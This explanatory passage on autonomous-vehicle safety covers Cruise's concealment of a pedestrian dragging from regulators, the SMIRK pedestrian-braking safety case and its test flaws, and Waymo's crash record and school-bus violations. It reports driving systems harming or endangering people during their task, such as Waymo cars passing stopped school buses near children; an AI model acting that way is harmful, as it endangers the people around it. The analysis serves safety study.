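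By then Cruise was rebutting news stories that blamed the robotaxi alone. It showed reporters a video that ended at the impact. For hours after senior managers knew about the dragging, its staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately.

NHTSA asked by email that morning whether the car or a remote assistant could have detected that the pedestrian was trapped. Cruise's notes for the meeting describe the second movement as the "biggest issue", but nobody from the company mentioned it to the agency. Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video and let the agency see the movement for itself, but the presenter's internet connection kept failing. NHTSA received the video file later that day. Cruise's written reports to the agency, due one day and ten days after the crash, both left out the dragging.

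Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to filing a false report with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two findings can be reconciled because, according to Cruise's own summary, the law firm's conclusion about intent concerns the spoken briefings of 3 October, while the criminal charge concerned a written report. Quinn Emanuel also interviewed no regulators.

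Cruise's silence about the dragging mattered for safety because cars with the defect were still on the road. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall record. A regulator who knew about the dragging could have asked the same question and insisted on an answer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which says it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later.

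Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every crash report. A paralegal had drafted the first report on this crash, and a deputy general counsel had approved the wording. Cruise created the post of chief safety officer after the crash.

The consequences went beyond the permits. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight. The criminal case added a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. Koopman argues that the lack of openness hurt Cruise far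 more than the crash did, though the two are hard to separate, because without the dragging Cruise would have had little to leave out. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped doing business and none of its driverless software was running on public roads.

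## A pedestrian braking system taken through the standards

Outsiders still can't tell whether Cruise's engineers had listed the risk of dragging a trapped person, because companies rarely publish their safety analyses. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that relies on machine learning, is an exception. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) set out its requirements, its test results and a complete safety argument for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and released the code and 185 gigabytes of image data. RISE, a Swedish research institute, developed SMIRK with several engineering firms in a two-year project. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, so it has no accident record. It demonstrates a method, showing each step from "the car might hit someone" to a numerical target that a neural network has to meet.

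SMIRK assists a driver who is still steering. Its radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their current speed and direction. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and can block the braking if it doesn't. If the detection also passes a last check against hand-written rules, such as that a pedestrian can't be in mid-air, SMIRK brakes with full force.

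### Rating the hazards

The Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA) is an early step in ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard. Engineers combine something the system might do wrong with a driving situation, for example braking for no reason on a country road with another car close behind. They then rate this hazardous event on three scales:

| Scale | What it measures | Classes |
|---|---|---|
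| Severity | How badly people would be hurt | S1: light or moderate injuries; S2: severe injuries, survival probable; S3: survival uncertain, or death |
| Exposure | How often the car is in that situation | E1: very rarely; E2: under 1% of driving time; E3: 1% to 10%; E4: over 10% |
| Controllability | Whether the people involved could still avoid the harm | C1: at least 99% of drivers could; C2: at least 90%; C3: fewer than 90% |

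Each scale also has a class 0, for events that need no further grading.

Exposure covers only the driving situation, not the likelihood that the system fails. The HARA deliberately excludes the failure rate because its result will determine how rare failures have to be. If engineers could count a low failure rate at this stage, they would get an easier target based on reliability they have yet to demonstrate.

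The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, or QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers read it from a lookup table, which follows a simple rule. They could equally add up the three class numbers:

An S + E + C total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, 7 gives ASIL A, and 6 or less gives QM.

A higher grade requires stricter development. At ASIL D, for example, engineers have to keep dangerous random hardware failures below about one in 100 million hours, compared with one in 10 million at ASIL C.

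Borg and colleagues held a HARA workshop with people from every partner organisation and identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian. They rated its severity as very high but its controllability as high, because the driver can still brake. The second is that SMIRK might brake when it shouldn't, which they call ghost braking. They rated its severity as high, because it can kill, and its controllability as very low, because the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

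They assigned no classes and no ASIL. The project's page, RISE's *SMIRK*, states that the team assumed compliance with ISO 26262, which was outside the project's scope. The ratings below are therefore only illustrative, though severity and controllability follow the workshop's descriptions.

| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian crossing a country road, driver at the wheel | S3 | E3 | C1 | 7 | ASIL A |
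| Brakes fully for a traffic cone with a car close behind, driver at the wheel | S2 | E4 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Misses the same pedestrian, no driver | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Brakes for the same cone, no driver | S2 | E4 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |

When the car has a driver, false braking gets a higher grade than failing to brake for a pedestrian, although the pedestrian is more likely to die than anyone endangered by false braking. If the system fails to brake, the driver is in about the same position as in a car without it, whereas false braking creates a new danger. A team that looked only at severity would put most of its effort into preventing missed pedestrians.

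Without a driver, the hazard of missing a pedestrian goes up two grades, even though the software, road and pedestrian are the same. A robotaxi in a city also encounters pedestrians on nearly every trip, which would raise the exposure to E4 and the grade to D.

These grades depend on the analyst's judgement. If an analyst decided that cars meet pedestrians on country roads less than 1% of the time, the first event would drop to QM. A controllability grade of C1 means that at least 99 in 100 drivers would avoid the harm, which is the kind of assumption Boeing made about pilots. A driver who is steering is presumably more alert than the operator in Tempe, but nobody measured this for SMIRK. The HARA does at least list the assumption in its own column, where a reviewer can question it.

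SMIRK's HARA also doesn't quite fit its operational design domain. The most obvious danger of ghost braking is that a car behind may crash into the one that brakes, but the domain the team defined has no other traffic, so strictly speaking the exposure to that event is zero. The team was probably thinking of real roads, which is sensible, but the hazard ratings then assume traffic that the domain excludes.

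### What each standard adds

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Such malfunctions would include a frozen camera or a memory fault that blocks the brake signal. But SMIRK can also miss a pedestrian when every part is working, much as Uber's car misjudged Elaine Herzberg.

It can also brake too early without any malfunction. At 70 km/h, the top speed in its domain, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. To stop at 7 m/s² it needs

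v² ÷ 2a = 19.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

SMIRK brakes fully as soon as it confirms a pedestrian less than four seconds ahead, so it could stop about 50 metres short of someone standing in the road. That could easily surprise a driver behind, although the software would be following its specification. The workshop's definition of ghost braking is broad enough to include braking too early, but the requirements that followed cover only objects the software mistakes for people.

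ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm of this kind. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or inadequate performance. Engineers test the dangerous scenarios they know about, search for ones they don't, and change the function if too much risk remains. The Tempe software had a gap in its specification because it gave pedestrians away from crosswalks no explicit crossing goal. Cruise's software had a performance problem because it misjudged the location of the impact.

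Neither standard gives much guidance on how to specify training data or judge a trained model. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses this. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by the outputs, design errors or hardware faults of the vehicle's AI components, and describes properties that engineers can use to build a safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover specific techniques such as deep neural networks in detail.

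UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The standard, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. SMIRK is outside its scope because a driver is in charge, but the standard would apply to a robotaxi that used the same detector. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) similarly treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for cars at Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving within its domain, and adds UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083.

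When Borg and colleagues wrote their paper, ISO 21448 was still a draft and ISO/PAS 8800 had yet to appear. The rules are still changing:

| Document | Current edition | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Second edition at an early working-draft stage |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Revision due; a series of full standards planned |
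| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | None yet | Still in draft in 2026 |

In October 2026, Part 10 of ISO 26262, which contains guidelines, reached the draft-standard stage, and ISO registered the first parts of a planned series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. ISO/IEC's planned TS 22440 isn't specific to cars. According to DIN's German project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI that helps to design safety functions. SMIRK's detector is in the first group. The comment period for Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until TS 22440 comes out, engineers have TR 5469, a 2024 ISO/IEC report that describes methods on the same subject.

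### From a hazard to a number

For the machine-learning part, the SMIRK team used AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) developed at the University of York and set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with part of the safety argument, and together they require 34 documents or other items of evidence.

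The team began with a single requirement for the whole system, that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They split this requirement in two. The "if" means that SMIRK must not miss pedestrians, so the detector must identify them whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision. The "only if" rules out ghost braking, so the system must also reject inputs that don't resemble its training data.

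"Identify pedestrians" is still too vague to test, so the team wrote measurable requirements. For example, the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The team adapted most of these requirements from Gauerhof and colleagues' *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), which deals with pedestrian crossings.

One threshold, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond within four seconds also came from guidance. Unlike Boeing, Borg and colleagues say they checked their figure, first in a feasibility study and later in system tests. Those tests show that a detector that meets the threshold can work in the simulator, but not how many deaths a detector with 93% accuracy would allow.

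The team held a formal inspection before finalising the requirements. Reviewers from the partner organisations each read the document from an assigned perspective, then met to compare their findings. The inspection led to two new requirements, that the detector must work for pedestrians of any size and that it must work for pedestrians of any appearance.

### What the data had to contain

The team wrote 20 requirements for the data under four headings: relevance to the domain, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the images had to include pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away and at every speed from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and no box drawn around a pedestrian could be more than 10% too large in any dimension.

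The simulator supplied eight human figures, including a child and a male construction worker. Scripts moved each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and starting points. Five basic shapes, such as a cone and a cube, stood in for objects that shouldn't trigger the brakes. The team then divided the figures among three sets of images:

| Data set | Figures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
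| Development | Two men and a woman | Training and tuning |
| Internal test | A different woman and man | Testing by the developers |
| Verification | Another woman, the child, the construction worker | Testing by engineers who had not worked on the model |

No figure appears in two sets, so the detector couldn't do well simply by remembering a figure from training.

Written requirements make gaps easier to find. The data were supposed to include people standing still, but the scripts moved every pedestrian at between 1 and 4 metres a second. The requirement for partly hidden pedestrians is also weaker than it sounds, because the tests count people as hidden only when they are at the edge of the picture, and include nobody standing behind a parked car.

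### The results

On the verification images, the detector gave these results, first by itself and then with the check for unfamiliar inputs:

| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
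| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also located pedestrians to within 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, about half the time allowed. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements.

The last row of the table contradicts that conclusion. The requirement is that 99% of five-image runs have no more than one miss, so at most 1% of runs may fail. The test used a limit of 3%. The complete system failed 2.3% of runs, so it passes the test but fails the requirement as written.

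That row matters because misses tend to come in clusters. A single missed image loses a tenth of a second, but a cluster can use up the whole braking distance. With the check switched on, the system misses about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, two or more would occur in about 0.4% of five-image runs. The actual figure is about six times higher, as one would expect if the misses have a common cause.

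The false positives are also easy to misread. The tests score each detection by dividing the overlap between the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. Any detection that scores below 0.5 counts as a false positive, even if the box contains part of a real pedestrian. With the check on, the system rejected all the basic shapes, and most of the remaining false positives were distant children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been correct. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled with the idea that a detected pedestrian can be a false positive, and they recommend internal training on it.

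### The construction worker

The check for unfamiliar inputs uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild images like those it was trained on, so a large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK doesn't brake and leaves the driver in control. The check is off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people.

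SMIRK needs this check because the detector by itself gave too many false positives on both test sets. On the internal test images, the check cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and added only 20 missed pedestrians. On the verification images, it cut false positives from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

Nearly all the extra misses involve the construction worker. Misses of males in the verification set rose from 54 to 2,600, and he is the only adult male in it. The training images contained no one dressed like him, so the check apparently classifies him as something other than a person. The three verification figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the close-range images should show him. That puts his miss rate within 50 metres at roughly 8%, above the 7% limit. The overall rate of 3.2% hides this because the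 system rarely misses the other two.

The team's log of known errors includes children, partly hidden pedestrians and close range. The team singled out children as the most troublesome group and showed that the system met its requirements for them. The log omits the construction worker, although one would expect to find such a person on foot on a country road and the inspection had added a requirement about appearance.

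The veto relies on the driver. It guards against ghost braking, which a driver can't counteract, but it also makes the system miss more pedestrians, and a driver can often make up for that. The trade is reasonable with somebody at the wheel. In a car with no driver, the same veto would let the car keep driving towards a person because their clothes were unfamiliar. A team that moved this detector into a robotaxi would have to go back to the HARA, even if it changed no code.

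### Tests of the whole system

The team also ran SMIRK in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with basic shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the construction worker in four scenarios, and never for a shape. Two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision, but they passed because the requirement was only that SMIRK start to brake.

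In one of these collisions, the car slowed from 11 metres a second to 3.1 before hitting a pedestrian who had started 15 metres ahead. In the other, which is harder to explain, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres a second. The two were closing at about 19 metres a second, which left roughly a second for braking, enough to slow the car by several metres a second. SMIRK recorded no delay between the radar's first warning and the brake command, so the time was probably lost in the radar or the brakes, but the pass criterion gave no reason to investigate.

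Borg and colleagues chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations by pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values at least once. But six types of pedestrian and five walking directions make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios can't cover them all, and the published list covers 21. Only one scenario has a pedestrian coming straight towards the car, and it is the one that ended in a collision at almost full speed.

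### A piece of the argument in words

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram of claims, each resting on narrower claims or on evidence. A small part of SMIRK's looks like this:

- Claim: the pedestrian recogniser meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain.
  - Assumption: those requirements are correct, which depends on the HARA.
  - Claim: the recogniser identifies pedestrians well enough.
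    - Evidence: results on the verification images, overall and for each group of pedestrians.
  - Claim: it rejects inputs that don't resemble the training data.
    - Evidence: the design of the check and its results with the basic shapes.
  - Claim: the detector's requirements properly reflect the system's requirements.
    - Evidence: the records of the formal inspection.

This layout helps a reviewer see what depends on what. The construction worker weakens the claim about identifying pedestrians. If ghost braking can kill only where there is other traffic, the problem lies in the assumption at the top, which better test results won't fix. The diagram can't show whether the evidence is good, so a weak safety case can look as tidy as a strong one.

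### What a machine-learning engineer would do anyway

Much but not all of this work is ordinary good practice in machine learning. The verdicts below are judgements, since nobody has given the same task to a team without the method.

| Step | Would a capable engineer do it unprompted? |
|---|---|
| Hold back test images and tune the detection threshold | Yes |
| Keep each figure in only one data set | Probably |
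| Break the results down by type of pedestrian | Probably, at least for some types |
| Add a check for unfamiliar inputs | Perhaps, though with less idea of which errors it should prevent |
| Measure runs of images as well as single ones | Perhaps |
| Rate ghost braking separately and notice that the driver can't correct it | Less likely |
| Trace every threshold back to a hazard | Unlikely |
| Write down the known errors and how the car should respond to each | Unlikely |
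| State the assumptions on which the whole argument depends | Unlikely |

The steps that come mainly from the method concern what the numbers are for. A strong engineer could probably build a better detector than SMIRK's, a small off-the-shelf model that the team trained for only ten passes through the data. But the engineer would still have to decide whether the remaining errors should be missed pedestrians or ghost braking. That depends on who else can prevent the harm, and the training data doesn't include that information. Knowing how to do a HARA helps with this decision, and researchers have started to test whether AI models can do one too.

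The mistakes in SMIRK's safety case complicate this. Someone without safety training could spot the mismatch between 1% and 3% by comparing a sentence with a table, and could spot the missing pairs too. People who knew the method made these mistakes or overlooked them, so general care and ability would have helped. But the mismatch is visible only because the method required the team to write down a limit and publish the test against it, which a project that simply reported high accuracy would not have done.

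### A simulator and an empty road

All these results come from a simulator and an exceptionally easy domain. The road is a clearly marked country road in bright daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stays upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Almost nothing in the background changes except the clouds. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the basic shapes share another. Some of the same researchers had earlier run very similar tests in two simulators and found that the results differed considerably between them.

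This objection is decisive against using SMIRK on a road, and the team agrees. On its page, RISE rules out any use in real vehicles. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but say the work on data and deployment would change the most.

It is weaker as an objection to the method. If an empty road and one pedestrian require 34 items of evidence, and mistakes still get through, a city is unlikely to need less analysis. But the simulator makes the method look easier than it is. Its catalogue lists every object that can appear, so the team could say what a complete data set would contain. No such list exists for a real street, and much of the effort under ISO 21448 goes into searching for what a list would leave out.

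Because the domain is narrow, something also has to keep the car inside it. An early version of the check examined the whole camera image and showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog. It couldn't pick out the basic shapes, so the team limited the check to the area around the detected object. The narrower check could pick out the shapes, but the system lost a way to notice that the car had left its domain. SMIRK's safety case makes no claim about darkness or people lying on the road, so it would cover neither the Tempe crash nor the Cruise crash.

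## Waymo and school buses: what a good driving record leaves out

Unlike SMIRK, which has never braked for a real pedestrian, Waymo has a long record on public roads. The robotaxi company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles there without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That record is the best available evidence that a developer can make a system safe by learning from data and testing at scale. Yet during the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and some did so after the company had installed a fix.

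### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo itself publishes the comparison. The human column is an estimate of the crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and both columns include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
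| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require it to file. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

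People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. This correction is an estimate, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Analysts also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes for human drivers, and this adjustment is easy to get wrong. Waymo's figures include each of its vehicles that crashes, whereas police record a collision between two human drivers as one crash. In 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles. Counting crashes for human drivers but vehicles for Waymo would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

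The 95% reduction is probably the weakest figure, since it is based on three crashes. Waymo takes each crash's severity from police reports, and classes it as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If three other serious crashes were missing for that reason, the reduction would still be about 90%.

### Outside checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' robotaxis and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Their rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

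The two comparisons use very different human crash rates for San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The studies cover different years and areas, and Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives busy districts more weight, but a fivefold gap shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, about half the lower benchmark.

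Teoh and colleagues point out several limitations. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but was based on only two crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests its cars were driving on slower roads. About half the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes.

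As Teoh and colleagues also note, crashing less often than people do doesn't by itself make a system safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems about right. The evidence that Waymo prevents injuries on city streets is good, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it because of a few alarming videos.

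### What mileage can prove

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of event, such as a death. The true rate could still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If events are independent and happen at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−rn).

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so

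upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. RAND's 2016 study *Driving to Safety* applied it to deaths. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet that wanted to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse would need

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Each death, whoever caused it, raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match human drivers |
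|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 711 million |

Waymo's mileage is now close to the first of these figures, but the company publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Serious injuries are easier to compare because they are more common. Waymo has had three such crashes, which puts the upper bound on the expected number at 7.8. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, so chance can't explain the difference.

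The formula also assumes that the fleet stays the same, but Waymo regularly changes its software and adds up the miles of every version. In the autumn of 2025 its cars drove about two million miles a week, and one release was in broad use for about seven weeks, or about 14 million miles. Even with no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate is about 21 per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the human rate, so nobody can show by mileage alone that a new release is safe before the next one replaces it.

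### How an average hides a hazard

An overall crash rate combines many hazards, and Waymo's cars handle some much better than others. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS sample, the other vehicle usually ran into the Waymo.

A fleet's overall crash rate can fall while a rare hazard remains. Suppose a fleet has 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and in one of them a car hits a child beside a school bus. A new release cuts the other 66 to 50 but doesn't prevent the school bus crash. The total falls to 51, a 24% improvement, although children at bus stops are in as much danger as before.

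The crash rate also leaves out near misses. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped bus while a child is still on the pavement breaks the law and creates a hazard without crashing. Waymo has stressed that nobody was hurt in the school-bus cases. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 violations between them by December 2025. By the rule of three, no injuries in 25 violations is consistent with an injury rate as high as 12%. The true rate is probably far lower, because the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, but the lack of injuries is not much evidence that it is lower.

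### Why the cars drove past the buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA (2025), which opened an investigation in October, said the car passed the bus's extended crossing arm near the children getting off, and then its extended stop arm. The agency inferred from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the event an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The phrase fits even less well here than it did when Kyle Vogt used it about the Cruise crash, because Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week.

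Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). For some time, the company had programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of its way.

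| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet is using the August software |
| 22 September | Waymo's own monitoring picks up the first event it later links to the defect |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent fix, outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | It installs the fix |
| By 24 November | Austin's school district has counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
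| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more buses in Austin |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

In one of the Austin cases, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

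Nothing had broken, and both functions had a sensible purpose. As with Uber's suppression of braking and Cruise's pull-over, a rule meant to prevent one problem caused another. Drivers shouldn't obstruct a moving school bus, but they must not pass one that has stopped with its lights flashing. An analyst who asked when the command "move out of the way of a priority vehicle" would be unsafe should have thought of the stopped bus fairly quickly. It would have been harder to foresee that a change to the prediction software would trigger the conflict, because the engineers who made that change may not have been thinking about buses. This is a reason to repeat the hazard analysis whenever a change affects the inputs to a safety-related rule, which Boeing failed to do when it gave MCAS more power.

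Waymo deserves some credit for its monitoring, which found the first event without a complaint or a citation. Its engineers later noticed that the rate was rising. But the fleet kept driving for the 56 days between that first event and the end of the installation. Waymo could have gone back to the older software during that time, though that might have undone improvements elsewhere.

Much of the other evidence came from cameras on the buses. Federal crash reporting wouldn't have revealed the pattern, because these were not crashes. Monitoring of cars in service therefore has to count events that could lead to an injury. For this hazard, the useful measure is the share of stopped buses that a car passes, and somebody has to define it before the data can show a problem.

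### The remote assistant's answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students, with the bus's red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published while the investigation was still open.

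The car had acted correctly until a human assistant gave it wrong information. The assistant was part of the system that drove past the bus, so an analysis that covers only the software leaves out one of the controllers. Similarly, in Koopman's earlier example, an assistant told a Waymo that a red light was green.

STPA would treat the assistant's answer as a command and ask what could make it wrong. The NTSB hasn't said why the assistant answered "No", so the possible explanations in this table are conjectures:

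| Question for the analyst | Why it matters here |
|---|---|
| What does the assistant see, and for how long? | The lights flash, so a short look may catch them while they are dark |
| Can the assistant misread the question? | It asks two things at once, and "No" could mean "not a school bus" or "signals off" |
| What does the car do if the answer conflicts with its own sensors? | This car had already stopped for the bus |
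| Which wrong answer does more harm? | A wrong "yes" costs a short wait, and a wrong "no" can cost a child's life |

The last row suggests designing the car to need much stronger evidence to go than to stay. For example, it might wait until the bus moves off or require a second assistant to agree.

Like the operator in Tempe, the assistant isn't an independent check, because the car requests help only in difficult cases, where low sun or an unusual pattern of lights may confuse the assistant too.

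Remote support can also run short of staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and overloaded the support team, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. A team large enough for requests that arrive at random can be far too small when hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason.

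Cars would not necessarily be safer without assistants. Later in January, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out between queuing cars. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how an assistant in Novi called 911 and later had the car move to the kerb. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but such an audit is a poor substitute for finding out how often the assistants' answers are wrong.

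### Checking that a fix works

When Waymo filed its recall in December, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had improved the cars "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Wilkins (2025) reported in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that Austin's schools had already logged at least one violation since Waymo finished installing the update.

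The earlier violations were frequent enough that the fix could be checked quickly. Austin counted 19 in about three months, or roughly three a fortnight. If the fix had done nothing, two school weeks would have passed without a violation by chance about 5% of the time, so a clean fortnight would have been fairly good evidence that it had helped, and a clean month very good evidence. A single violation in the first three weeks would still have been fewer than before. The fix may well have helped, but it hadn't removed the hazard.

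One reason is that the hazard had more than one cause:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Would the recall's fix remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car calculates that it is blocking the bus | Waymo's recall filing | Yes, if it works as intended |
| A remote assistant wrongly reports that the signals are off | The event of 12 January | No |
| The car has trouble recognising the lights | Waymo later collected data on lighting patterns with Austin's schools | Perhaps partly |
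| A cause that existed before August 2025 | Atlanta's schools have reported cases since May 2025 | Unknown |

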